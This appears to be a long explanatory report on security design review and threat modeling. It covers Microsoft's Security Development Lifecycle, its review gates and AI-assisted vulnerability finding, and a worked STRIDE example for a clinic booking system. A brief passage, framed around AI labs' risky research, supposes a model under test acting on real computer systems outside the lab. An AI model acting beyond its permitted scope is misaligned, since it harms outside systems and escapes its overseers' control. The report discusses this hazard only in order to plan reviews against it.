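# Security design review and threat modeling in software firms, and what AI labs could borrow for risky research

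## What is a security design review, and where did it come from?

A security design review examines the design of a planned or existing system for ways someone could attack or misuse it. Software firms try to hold the review before they build or ship a product, while the design is still easy to change. The usual method is threat modeling, a structured way to list what could go wrong with a system and decide what to do about it, generally from a diagram. Microsoft wrote down its first such method in 1999. In 2004 it made threat modeling part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), its company-wide set of required security activities and checkpoints. Adobe and Cisco later modeled their own programs on the SDL, according to Microsoft (2012).

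### Basic terms

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, gives definitions close to common usage. A threat is something that could happen and have a bad effect. An attacker, which the guide calls a "threat actor", is the person or group the threat comes from. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and an attack is the act of exploiting it. A mitigation is a change that removes a threat or makes it less likely or less harmful.

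Suppose an email service lets users who have forgotten their password log in by naming their first school. The attacker might be a former partner. The threat is that this person gets in and reads the owner's mail, and the vulnerability is that many other people know the answer or can look it up. One mitigation is to replace the question with a one-time code sent to the owner's phone.

The school question is a design flaw, because programmers could build the feature without error and it would still let the wrong person in. Cornucopia's *Credential Recovery*, a copy of a checklist from the software security nonprofit OWASP, rules out "secret questions" at all three levels of strictness. A companion page, Cornucopia's *Insecure Design*, explains more generally that perfect code cannot repair an insecure design, because the design never included the protection it needed.

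A coding mistake is a different sort of defect. The standard example is the buffer overrun, which Microsoft (2003) described as an industry-wide problem. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for input such as a name typed into a form. If the programmer forgets to check the input's length, an entry too long for the buffer spills into neighboring memory, where it can crash the program or run instructions that an attacker has hidden in it. The plan to ask for a name is sound, and the repair may take only a line or two of code.

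The two kinds of defect have to be found in different ways. Microsoft already had a tool that scanned the entire Windows code base every couple of weeks and flagged anything resembling a buffer overrun. A scanner like that would not flag the school question, because the code does exactly what its designers wanted. Somebody has to look at the design and ask who else might know the answer. A professional body for computing launched the IEEE Center for Secure Design in 2014. The center's *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* observed that the field had put more effort into finding coding bugs than design flaws.

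Design flaws and coding mistakes often combine. Microsoft used to ship its server version of Windows with a web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), already running, and many customers did not know it was there. Because of that design choice, one coding mistake in IIS exposed machines whose owners had never asked for a web server.

### Origins at Microsoft

People analyzed threats to computer systems long before anyone had a method for it. In 1999, Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modeling at Microsoft, published an analysis of smart-card security with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Shostack recalls in *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* that they talked on the phone a lot and thought carefully, an approach for experienced professionals with time to spare.

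On April 1 of the same year, two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, published "The Threats to our Products" in an internal company journal. Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, calls it the first paper to structure the process of finding threats. It introduced STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that people can use as prompts when reviewing a design. The paper did not reach the public for more than a decade. According to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, the company had done threat modeling before, but this was the first time it had written it down as a repeatable procedure.

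A method on paper had not changed how Microsoft built software, and the pressure to change came largely from worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to measurements of traffic reaching two research networks in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* by Moore and Shannon (2001). At its peak it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It exploited a bug in IIS that researchers had discovered on June 18, and it infected only machines whose owners had not installed the fix. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, gives an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion for the worm and its later strains. The Nimda worm also hit Microsoft products in 2001, and Slammer and Blaster followed in 2003.

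Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, described the mood there in a retrospective the company published twenty years later. Howard belonged to a small group, the Secure Windows Initiative, that visited development teams one at a time to help them secure their features. The visits worked, but Microsoft was too large for the group to keep up, and teams kept asking the same questions. Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc put the answers into a book, *Writing Secure Code*. After the worms, some customers began to reconsider using IIS. That autumn, the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, stopped development to train its staff and hunt for security bugs. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, and left him a copy of the book.

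Gates sent his memo to all full-time staff on January 15, 2002. He made "Trustworthy Computing" Microsoft's highest priority and told employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full text below a mocking introduction that raised the possibility that the memo was a "PR smokescreen".

After the memo, the company committed money and time to security. More than 11,000 Windows engineers stopped all development work for ten weeks of security training, testing and analysis. Customers were already testing their next product, Windows Server 2003, so the engineers had to build threat models and search existing code at the same time. They changed the design as well as the code. They removed a feature for discovering nearby devices, which a server does not need, and disabled or restricted more than 20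 services that had previously started automatically, including IIS.

A finance executive put the cost of this "security push" at about $100 million. Steve Lipner, who directed the company's security assurance work, told Redmond Magazine (*Microsoft Exec*, 2002) that the figure was probably low. Ten weeks from 11,000 people is about 2,100 years of work, so $100 million would cover less than $50,000 a year for each engineer, which supports Lipner's view.

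Microsoft also reported that threat-model analysis turned up half of the bugs found during the push. This is striking early evidence for the value of reviewing designs, but it comes from a press release issued ten days before the product went on sale, with no count of the bugs or indication of their severity. The engineers also did threat modeling first, so it had the first chance to find bugs that later steps might also have caught.

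Managers cannot stop work on a company's main product for ten weeks every year. Lipner and Howard (2005) explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the security pushes had squeezed work that belonged in every phase of a project into a short period. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) spread that work across the whole project, from first plans to release. Senior management approved it, and Microsoft launched it in July 2004, the date Lipner gives in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

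Accounts of the SDL usually describe it as mandatory from 2004, but in March 2005 Lipner and Howard were still writing that it "is becoming mandatory" for software that handles personal or sensitive information, runs in organizations or connects to a network. Stand-alone programs such as games for very young children were exempt. Howard told eWEEK that month that the requirement covered about 90 percent of the products Microsoft shipped. Microsoft still describes the SDL as fundamental to how it develops products.

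### The four questions

Threat modeling methods multiplied after 1999, and people used the same terms to mean different things. Shostack noted in 2008 that some people used "threat" for the attacker and others for what the attacker might do, and that "threat model" could mean either a list of requirements or the analysis of a finished design. Many practitioners have since settled on four questions that leave the choice of technique open. The questions appear in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, including Shostack. He developed the original wording between 2006 and 2014 and explains the reasons for it in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024).

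- *What are we working on?* The team describes the system, often with a sketch on a whiteboard. Some versions, including the one in *Threat modeling* (2020), a paper from KU Leuven, have "building" in place of "working on". Shostack resists the change because it invites people to reopen everything they have already built, when the part in progress is the part they can still alter cheaply.
- *What can go wrong?* The team lists threats, with or without prompts such as STRIDE. The everyday phrasing heads off arguments about what counts as a threat, and people with no security training can answer it.
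- *What are we going to do about it?* The team may mitigate a threat, eliminate it by changing the design, transfer the risk to someone else or accept it. Asking only how to fix the problem would hide the last two options.
- *Did we do a good enough job?* The team looks back at the analysis and at whether anyone acted on it.

OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* sorts its collection of techniques by the same questions, because most techniques address at least one of them.

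Practitioners disagree slightly about the last question. Shostack's version asks whether the team did "a good job", which is meant to cover both effectiveness and efficiency. The manifesto's group added "enough" for organizations just starting out, but Shostack objects that "enough" is hard to define. A larger problem is that the question began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats, and a team can pass that check while overlooking a serious threat. When an anonymous reviewer of the 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack claimed only that they were useful.

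### A light form of hazard review

A hazard review examines how work could cause harm, by attack or by accident, before the work starts. In the chemical industry, a group of engineers can spend weeks on a full review, going through the plant's drawings pipe by pipe. A security design review is a similar kind of review. W3C's guide classes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that ties each concern to a particular component on a diagram. Threat modeling is narrower in scope than a hazard review because the people who devised it mostly had a hostile outsider in mind. But the four questions do not mention an attacker, and Shostack points out that they apply just as well to crossing a busy street.

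The review is light, partly because its designers have tried to make it short. Earlier versions of Microsoft's procedure had nine steps, and some had eleven, but by 2008 Shostack had reduced it to four.

Under the SDL, the product team does most of the work, including making the threat model, while a security advisor from a central group answers questions and reviews plans. That group is deliberately small relative to the engineering staff it serves. Shostack favors relying on non-experts because specialists are scarce and because engineers understand their own system's security better after analyzing it. He estimated that most people doing threat modeling at Microsoft in 2008 had at most two hours of recent training in it, which may not be enough. In its 2003 account of the push, Microsoft credited threat modeling with teaching staff to think like attackers. Five years later, Shostack reported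 that the advice to think like an attacker had meant nothing to many of them, and compared it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef.

Finally, the effort varies with the risk. The security advisor recommends milestones based on a project's size, complexity and risk, and a children's game can skip the process altogether. The design review is light, but the SDL as a whole is not. It also involves yearly training, code review, testing and an independent security review before release, and getting the company started took a ten-week shutdown.

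AI labs are a natural place to ask whether the practice transfers, because they work fast, as software firms do, and would soon drop a review that delayed every experiment by weeks. But some of their experiments can do harm before there is any product to release, so even a thorough final review before release would come too late. In the rest of this report, a risky research project means an AI experiment that could cause harm while it runs or through what it produces. For example, a model under test might act on real computer systems outside the lab, or a project might create a model or dataset that would be dangerous if it leaked. Microsoft has already extended the SDL to AI and machine learning, but it treats AI systems as products that need protection from new kinds of attack.

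## How does Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle work?

The SDL added security tasks and checkpoints to each phase of Microsoft's existing standard process for developing software: settling the requirements, designing the product, writing the code, testing it with outside users and releasing it. The Secure Windows Initiative, the group Howard had belonged to, became the central security team. It wrote the rules, trained engineers, supplied advisors and reviewed each product before release.

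Lipner and Howard described the process as it stood in 2005. An imaginary mail program, two years from release, shows how the steps fit together.

### From first plans to working code

The mail team starts by asking the central security team for a security advisor, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The advisor reviews plans, recommends milestones, makes sure the security team sets aside enough people for the project, and warns the product's managers if the security work falls behind. The product team writes its security goals into its planning documents so that requirements do not turn up at the last minute.

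In the design phase, the team decides the program's overall structure and identifies the parts on which its security depends. It also records the attack surface, which is every place an attacker could try to get in. A mail program that opens attachments automatically has a larger attack surface than one that waits for a click. The team has to question every addition and turn off features that most people do not need. By 2012, Microsoft's rule was that a feature should be off by default if fewer than 80 percent of users use it.

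The team then makes threat models, one component at a time. The people responsible for the code that opens attachments, for example, list what an attacker might want from that component and how the attacker could reach it. They estimate how likely each threat is to cause harm and choose mitigations. Some mitigations are new security features, such as encryption. Others are ordinary code that has to work correctly, and developers and testers use the threat model to see where to take the most care.

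A team can also set extra conditions for release. If attackers had heavily targeted the previous version of the mail program, its team might delay the new version until some months had passed without outsiders reporting a vulnerability that affected it.

While writing code, developers follow standards that help them avoid error-prone functions. They also use static-analysis tools, which scan code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. Testers use fuzzing, feeding a program malformed input to see whether it fails. For example, they might give the mail program thousands of damaged attachments. Engineers have to build or configure a fuzzing tool for each file format and network protocol, so they use the threat models to decide which to test first. Trained developers also read the code themselves because static-analysis tools miss some errors.

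Once the program has all its features and outside users are trying it, the product team holds a security push, with concentrated code review and testing. Lipner and Howard admit that the timing was a historical accident, because Windows Server 2003 happened to be at this stage in 2002. They kept it because the code is nearly final by then and the team can also examine unchanged code from earlier versions.

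### The Final Security Review

The central security team then decides, in a Final Security Review, whether the program is ready for customers. In 2005 this review took place two to six months before the software was finished, depending on the software's scope. The code had to be stable by then, with few changes expected apart from security fixes, so that the team reviewed nearly the same program that customers would receive.

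The advisor tells the product team in advance how extensive the review will be and what the reviewers will need. The product team fills out a questionnaire, and a member of the security team interviews them. The reviewers then re-examine bugs that were first labeled as security problems and later dismissed as harmless. This check matters because a team close to its deadline has an incentive to dismiss bugs.

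Reviewers also look at vulnerabilities recently reported in similar software and ask whether the new product could withstand the same attacks. For a major release, they add a penetration test, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Microsoft could hire outside contractors to help.

The review was meant to give the product team and top management an overall picture of how well the software was likely to resist attack. Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". No review could find every remaining vulnerability, so a pass would not have meant that the product had none. If the penetration testers found a lot of bugs, earlier steps had failed and similar bugs probably remained. The team was then supposed to return to the phase that had gone wrong and deal with the cause, for example by improving the training or the tools, rather than just fix those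 bugs and ship.

The review could still change a product late in its development. Microsoft first used it on Windows Server 2003, where it significantly affected the default settings.

Microsoft later published a fuller version of its rules, lightly edited for outsiders. In the 2012 edition, Microsoft's *Phase 5* schedules the review for four to six weeks before release and gives a length of a few days to six weeks, so the longest reviews would use up all the remaining time. The review could not begin until the team had finished its earlier milestones, including reviews of its threat models and bugs and a run of every required tool. The advisor then rechecked the threat models to make sure they were up to date and that the team had mitigated every known threat.

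### Blocked releases and exceptions

By 2012 the review had also become a stricter gate, a point that a project may not pass until a specified review is complete or someone has approved an exception. Teams rated security bugs against a standard called a "bug bar". No release could pass with a known vulnerability at any of the four levels on Microsoft's scale (critical, important, moderate or low). Online services also needed a security score of B or better.

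Taken literally, the rule meant that Microsoft would never ship a product with a known vulnerability. In practice there was some room for negotiation, because Microsoft allowed three outcomes:

- *Passed.* The team has corrected everything that the review found, and the advisor certifies that the product meets all the requirements.
- *Passed with exceptions.* The advisor and the team agree on a compromise over requirements that the team could not meet. The team logs the unresolved issues and corrects them in the next release.
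- *Escalated.* The two sides cannot agree, so the advisor cannot approve the product. The team must meet the requirements or ask senior management to decide.

A team that could not meet a requirement normally asked the advisor for an exception well before the final review. The advisor could grant it if, in their judgment, the overall security risk was "tolerable". If the dispute went to management, the advisor and the team wrote a joint report describing the risk and the reasons for not complying, which were usually commercial. The report typically went to the head of the business unit and to the executive responsible for security and privacy, who could overrule the advisor.

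Microsoft treated evasion more harshly than failure to meet a requirement. A team failed the review immediately if it falsely claimed that its product was "not subject to SDL" or released software without the proper approval. Such cases always went to executives. Even leaving out required documents counted as a failure.

The security review had one large gap because a team could release an early test version to the public before meeting the security requirements, as long as it completed the review before the final release. Privacy rules were stricter and also applied to test versions.

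Each team also had to prepare for vulnerabilities that the review had missed. A product without a maintenance team needed an emergency plan listing three to five engineers, three to five marketing staff and one or two managers, with someone available at all hours. When an outsider reported a vulnerability, Microsoft investigated why it hadn't been caught earlier. Depending on the cause, the company might update a scanning tool or order a review of a whole part of the product.

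### The designers' favorite step

Members of the central security team agreed that threat modeling was the most important part of the SDL. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this opinion rests on anecdotes and observation, and the people who held it also maintained the process.

They argued that bug counts understate the value of threat modeling, because a good threat model prevents bugs before anyone writes the code. That claim is plausible but hard to check, since nobody can count the bugs that a team never created. They also warned that threat modeling achieves nothing if the team does not act on the results, for instance by testing whether its mitigations work.

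They considered threat modeling, code review, scanning tools and fuzzing far more thorough ways to make software secure than penetration testing, which they used mainly to judge whether a product was ready.

### Which software the mandate covered

In 2005 the SDL applied to any product that met at least one of three criteria: it handled personal or sensitive information, people used it in an organization, or it connected to a network. Universities, government bodies and nonprofits counted as organizations. Exempt children's games still could not weaken the operating system's security. Microsoft had narrowed that exemption by 2012, when its list of covered products included any product aimed at, or attractive to, children aged 13 and under. The list also included software that downloads its own updates or accepts data from a source whose identity it has not checked.

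The SDL appears to have covered internal tools that people used regularly. The 2012 list includes any release commonly used within "any organization", which would include Microsoft. Microsoft also published a separate edition of the SDL for line-of-business applications, the programs a company uses to run its own operations, such as payroll. The SDL probably didn't cover a script that one engineer wrote for personal use.

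It is less clear whether the process covered research prototypes, because neither the 2005 criteria nor the 2012 list mentions them. A prototype running on a networked machine could meet the third criterion as written. But the Final Security Review was meant to determine whether software was ready for customers, so a prototype that never left the laboratory would not have reached it. Most of the 2012 entries also apply only to a "software release". The full process therefore probably applied only once someone decided to turn the prototype into a product.

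Because Microsoft published new requirements every six months, with three months' notice, it also had to decide which version each product should follow. A product generally had to meet the requirements in force on the day its team registered it for review, so that the team could plan its schedule. But at release, it had to meet every requirement more than a year old, and the security team could add a requirement at any time in response to a new threat.

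### The agile version

A schedule with a review months before release suits a product that takes two or three years to build. By the late 2000s, many teams were using agile methods, in which they work in short cycles called sprints, usually 15 to 60 days long, and may release something at the end of each one. Microsoft conceded that the SDL looked "heavyweight" to such teams, because it had designed the process for products like Windows and Office.

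One answer would have been a shorter list of requirements. Microsoft's Bryan Sullivan rejected that idea in Visual Studio Magazine's *Q&A* (2009), because it would have made the agile version less secure than the original. Microsoft kept all the requirements and sorted them by how often a team had to meet them. Microsoft's *SDL-Agile Requirements* gives three categories:

| Category | When the team does the work | Examples |
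|---|---|---|
| Every-sprint | In every sprint, or the team cannot release the software | Threat model new features; run code-analysis tools; confirm that each member has had security training in the past year |
| Bucket | At least one task per sprint from each of three groups: verification, design review and planning | Fuzz file formats; review the use of cryptography; update the list of emergency contacts |
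| One-time | Once per project, within a grace period of one month to one year | Choose a security advisor (one month); move to the latest compiler (one year) |

The SDL required threat modeling in every sprint, even though it takes considerable effort and is hard to automate. To keep the work manageable, Microsoft's *Applying SDL Tasks to Sprints* limits it to features that are new or changing in the current sprint. The team also makes a threat model of the whole product once, as a baseline.

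Threat modeling still fell to people with little experience. In Microsoft's *SDL-Agile Example*, two members of a fictional team volunteer to make the threat model, although nobody on the team knows how. They prepare by reading a book chapter and some of Shostack's writing. In the same sprint, the team also does its bucket tasks, which are measuring the attack surface, reviewing the cryptography and writing a security plan for publishing content.

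Teams chose their own order for the bucket tasks, but could not leave any task undone for more than six months. A team with two-week sprints has about 13 sprints in that time. A team with two-month sprints has three, so it would often have to do more than one task per bucket in a sprint to stay within the limit.

Microsoft acknowledged that this arrangement had a drawback, because teams could skip some requirements for some releases. Sullivan was right that no requirement had been removed from the list, but an individual release could reach customers before anyone had, for example, fuzzed its file formats. Microsoft accepted this to avoid slowing teams down. For the same reason, it did not require an occasional sprint devoted entirely to security. Microsoft's *Appendix T* explains that such a sprint would have delayed new features.

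The agile version was stricter than the original in one respect. A team had to meet the every-sprint requirements before releasing anything outside the company, including early test versions.

### The continuous version

Cloud services shortened the cycle further. By 2024, Microsoft was updating some services several times a day, which left no time for a separate review before each release. That March, Microsoft described its answer as "continuous SDL". Software collects data on each product's security throughout development, and a "compliance engine" compares the data with the requirements and triggers action when a product falls short. It also stores the evidence so Microsoft can later show why it considered a requirement met.

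Much of the data comes from CodeQL, a static-analysis tool. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Secure Software Development Initiative* (2024) reported that Microsoft was using CodeQL on 86 percent of the code repositories in its main commercial businesses. In pilot projects, teams dealt with 92 percent of the resulting action items on time. That figure shows that teams responded to the tool, but not that their products became more secure.

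Microsoft also kept changing the requirements. In 2023 it introduced six, retired six others and made major updates to 19. It accepted that it might never fully automate some requirements.

### The SDL in 2026

The SDL is still mandatory and now applies to all of Microsoft's development teams. Teams make threat models during design and update them as the product changes, and someone reviews the models for accuracy and completeness before release. An engineer other than the author must review new code, and automated tools also check it. Developers must fix whatever the tools find before a new build can pass its security review.

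Microsoft still uses a form of the Final Security Review, but the work is more divided. For online services, Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes a final check with a separate task for each requirement. A security manager and a privacy manager both verify that the team has completed each task. The office of Microsoft's chief information security officer advises companies to use human reviewers only for their most critical systems and to automate other controls.

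Microsoft now releases approved software in stages rather than to every customer at once. A new build goes first to the team that made it, then to all Microsoft employees, then to outside users who have opted in to early releases, and finally to everyone else. Microsoft can stop the release at any stage if something goes wrong, although its own staff are exposed to the problem before it is found.

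The largest recent change is the use of AI models to look for flaws. In April 2026, Microsoft announced plans in *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* to build advanced models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, into the SDL. A month later the company introduced MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 specialized AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), MDASH had already helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical.

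By July the Windows team was running MDASH on dedicated infrastructure. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) explains that the system first scans important parts of Windows for possible flaws. Several models then debate whether each one is real. A second system tries to prove the remaining flaws, so engineers don't waste time on false alarms. People still evaluate the findings, decide what to do about them and review the fixes.

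Other teams, including those for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and its identity systems, use MDASH alongside their existing reviews. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, MDASH's findings appear next to the code changes that engineers are already reviewing. A team can also set its build system to stop when MDASH reports a flaw, so the AI scanner can block code much earlier in a project than the Final Security Review did.

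Microsoft fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities in its November 2026 update, up from about 100 a month a year earlier, and credits AI for much of the increase (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

AI also speeds up repairs. Howard gave an example in a 2026 talk, reported in TechTargetジャパン's *なぜMicrosoftは脆弱性修正を13時間から15分にできたのか SDL進化の中身* (2026). For one type of fix to code that handles login tokens, AI agents cut the hands-on work from 13 hours to 15 minutes. The total time from finding the problem to resolving it fell less sharply, from 5.9 months to 1.6 months, so most of the remaining delay comes from steps other than writing the fix. Howard also warned that AI tools still write insecure code, and said that people should review that code as they would a novice engineer's.

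These results mostly concern mistakes in code. *Beyond the benchmark* lists ten vulnerabilities that MDASH found for one monthly update, and all ten are coding errors such as buffer overflows, not design flaws like the school question. MDASH does automate one part of threat modeling by mapping where untrusted input can enter a program. But Microsoft's product teams still have to make threat models of their designs, starting with a diagram.

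## How is a STRIDE threat model made?

A team makes a STRIDE threat model by drawing its system as a diagram and asking which of six kinds of threat apply to each part. For example, a clinic might plan to let patients book appointments on its website and to text each patient a reminder the day before. All six kinds of threat could arise in this system, and each violates a property that a secure system should have.

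| Threat | What happens | Property violated | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another person or system | Authentication | A stranger logs in as a patient |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity | A stranger moves a patient's appointment |
| Repudiation | Someone denies having done something | Non-repudiation | A patient denies having booked an appointment |
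| Information disclosure | Information reaches people who should not see it | Confidentiality | An employer obtains the list of patients |
| Denial of service | Users cannot get the service, or get a worse one | Availability | A prankster fills every free slot with fake bookings |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains abilities without permission | Authorization | A patient gains an administrator's control of the site |

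The definitions follow a chart that Shostack used in 2007 to teach Microsoft's engineers. Repudiation, which means denying an action, is the least familiar of the six. A denial can also be true, so the clinic needs evidence that would show whether it is.

The categories overlap. Someone who logs in as an administrator (spoofing) can then shut down the site (denial of service). *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and two colleagues on Microsoft's security staff, advises readers not to worry much about which label is correct. It matters more that the team notices the threat and writes it down.

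### Drawing the system

The usual picture is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element:

- *Outside parties*, drawn as rectangles, are people or systems that the team does not control. The clinic has one, the patient.
- *Processes*, drawn as circles, are running code. The clinic has a booking program and a reminder program.
- *Data stores*, drawn as two parallel lines, hold data at rest. The clinic has an appointment database.
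- *Data flows*, drawn as arrows, are data on the move. The clinic has four. The patient sends a request to the booking program, which writes the appointment to the database. The reminder program reads the next day's appointments from the database and texts the patient.

Microsoft chose this kind of diagram because it is easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve the flow of data.

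The team then adds trust boundaries, which are dotted lines marking where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. The clinic's diagram needs at least one, between the patient and everything else, and two of the four flows cross it. Tufts University lists other common boundaries, such as the one between the public internet and a private network. A program that receives data across a boundary often has to check who sent the data and whether it is safe to use.

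According to *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust" in the term "trust boundary", so the next edition of Shostack's textbook just says "boundary".

Hernan and colleagues offer some rules for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs someone who puts data in and someone who takes it out. Their diagram of a system that collects a company's sales figures at first had a database that nobody read. The customer had never mentioned reading it, and the omission mattered because a reader is another way for the figures to leak. There also has to be a process between a person and a data store, since data cannot get from one to the other without it.

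Another rule is to show whatever lies across a trust boundary only as an outside party. The clinic's diagram therefore shows the patient but not the booking page in the patient's browser. An attacker can send requests to the clinic without opening that page, so the page's checks offer no protection.

Real diagrams are larger than the clinic's. Diagrams at Microsoft typically had 10 to 150 elements in 2008, and Shostack (2014) mentions in *Attack Trees* a large online service whose diagram took four people several months.

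Shostack recommends starting with the whole system and adding detail later, which Microsoft learned to do after starting with the parts. The SDL called for a threat model of every new feature as well as one of the entire product. Small teams each owned a feature, so each team modeled its own, and the models were then very hard to combine. In his 2008 paper, Shostack cites this as a case of a rule's exact wording having unintended effects.

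### Writing down assumptions

The team also records its assumptions. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen treat this as part of the drawing step and later use the assumptions to decide which threats apply. For example, if the clinic keeps both programs and the database on one well-protected server, its team might assume that nobody can eavesdrop on the data passing between them, and so dismiss that threat for those two flows.

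An assumption can stop being true when someone changes another part of the system. *Threat Modeling Again, Threat Modeling Rules of Thumb*, a 2007 post by Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman, gives an example. Firefox would run a script included in the command that started it, which was reasonable as long as only the computer's user could start the browser that way. Firefox's developers then added a new type of web link that also started the browser. An attacker could put a script in such a link and take over the computer of anyone who followed it. The new link type had created a trust boundary that the developers had not noticed.

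Shostack is skeptical of listing assumptions at the start. In 2026, he recalled that Microsoft's old procedure began with an instruction to list them all, which is impossible, and that nobody ever returned to the list. Noting an assumption when the team relies on it is more practical. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, gave participants a form with space for assumptions beside each threat.

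### From the diagram to 29 prompts

When Microsoft's teams first used STRIDE, they asked about all six categories for every part of the diagram. Osterman recalls in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* that this did not work well, and that the teams eventually realized some categories make sense only for some kinds of element. The resulting table shows which questions to ask, and its last two columns apply it to the clinic.

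| Element type | Categories to consider | Number at the clinic | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 1 | 2 |
| Process | All six | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service (also repudiation if it holds logs) | 1 | 3 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | 8 | 29 |

A prompt here means one category applied to one element, such as "tampering with the appointment database". The patient gets only two prompts, one for a stranger impersonating a patient and one for a patient denying having done something. There are no others because the clinic does not control patients and cannot protect them from threats such as tampering. A data store gets no prompt for elevation of privilege because it only holds data and has no privileges of its own.

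Logs are an exception because they record who did what, which makes them the usual defense against repudiation. Someone who plans to deny an action may first try to delete the log or flood it with useless entries. The clinic's database holds appointments, not logs, so it keeps three prompts.

The table summarizes experience at one company. It grew out of an unpublished analysis by Hernan and Howard of vulnerabilities, including those reported to Microsoft. Shostack wrote that the table focuses on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates and that other organizations might extend or replace it. Shostack (2014) later extended it himself in *Threat Trees*, adding spoofing of data flows because some people naturally think of spoofing that way, although he expected the results to overlap heavily with other threats.

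Many prompts don't point to a real problem, so the main work is deciding which ones do. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* shows a tiny diagram that produces at least 18 threats, and Osterman says that many or most of them are not meaningful. For instance, if a program is supposed to accept requests from anyone, it does not matter who is calling.

### Three prompts followed through

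The first prompt to consider is spoofing, where someone poses as a patient. Suppose the clinic issues patients' login codes in numerical order. A patient with the code 40127 can guess that 40128 belongs to someone else, and can log in with it to read or cancel that person's appointments. *Threat Trees* lists predictable logins among the ways to impersonate a user and recommends strong randomness when a system assigns passwords. The clinic can issue long random codes instead.

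The team next considers information disclosure in the flow from the reminder program to the patient. If the text message names the department, anyone who glances at the patient's phone may learn that the patient is being treated for cancer. Encrypting the message in transit would not help, because the phone displays it in readable form. The team changes the message to give only the appointment time and ask the patient to log in for details.

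The last threat is repudiation by the patient. The clinic charges for missed appointments, and a patient who missed one denies having booked it. The team adds a log recording the time of each booking and the account that made it. The log would be weak evidence if patients could still guess each other's codes, so this mitigation depends on the new codes.

The log also changes the diagram. Because it is a data store that holds logs, it adds four prompts, and the flow into it adds three, bringing the total to 36. The team still has to add whoever reads the log to the diagram.

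Microsoft's training ranked mitigations by preference. Redesign came first, as with the shorter text message. Standard defenses, such as random codes or lists of who may open a file, came second. Third, a team could invent its own defense, but only with caution, because naive approaches rarely work in security. The last option was to accept the risk in line with company policy.

Teams also have to decide how far to pursue each threat, because an attacker may find a way around the mitigation. Shostack's *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* recommends addressing the most direct threats across the whole system first, just as a homeowner should put locks on all the doors before worrying about a burglar who cuts the alarm wire.

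A prompt as broad as "tampering" can still leave people without ideas, so Microsoft also wrote checklists of known attacks for each combination of category and element. Each checklist is a tree, with a general threat at the top and specific ways to carry it out below. Microsoft's 2006 book on the SDL had 12 of these trees.

Hernan and colleagues show what a tree can add with an example in which salespeople send their sales figures to a central server over the internet. They first go through the diagram, including tampering with that flow, and then turn to the tree for tampering with a data flow. One question in the tree is whether anything, such as a time stamp or a counter, stops a person from sending a valid message again. The earlier analysis had not raised this possibility, and a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice and win. The likely fix is to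 give each file its own random number so that the server can recognize a duplicate.

Hernan and colleagues think even experienced security staff could easily overlook this attack. But the trees cover only what someone has already thought of. Each tree in Shostack's book ends with a branch labeled "other".

### Shortening the list

Twenty-nine prompts are manageable, but a diagram with 150 elements would produce hundreds. One remedy is to merge similar elements if they use the same technology and lie on the same side of every trust boundary. The clinic's two programs meet this condition if they run on the same server with the same permissions. Merging them reduces the prompts for processes from 12 to 6. The two flows to and from the database can also be merged, which leaves three flows and reduces their prompts from 12 to 9. Together, these merges reduce the total from 29 to 20.

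The merger loses some detail, so no prompt leads the team to ask whether the booking program could misuse the reminder program, for example by making it text thousands of strangers.

A team can also begin at the trust boundaries, where threats tend to cluster. Shostack suggests this as the default, but he accepts going through the elements in turn, or taking one threat category at a time and looking for it everywhere.

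Practitioners disagree about whether to examine what happens inside a boundary. Osterman's first rule of thumb is that a team can ignore data that has not crossed a boundary. Hernan and colleagues have some sympathy with that view, but note that anything can fail and that the diagram may be wrong. If the clinic later moves its database to another machine, a flow that looked internal will travel over a network. They recommend still examining internal flows, but with less effort.

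Another, more controversial rule of Osterman's allows a team to dismiss a threat if the attacker would already need to be running a program on the victim's computer with the same privileges as the team's own software. The argument is that such an attacker has already won. Readers replied that this excuses the makers of operating systems too easily, because one of an operating system's jobs is to protect programs from each other.

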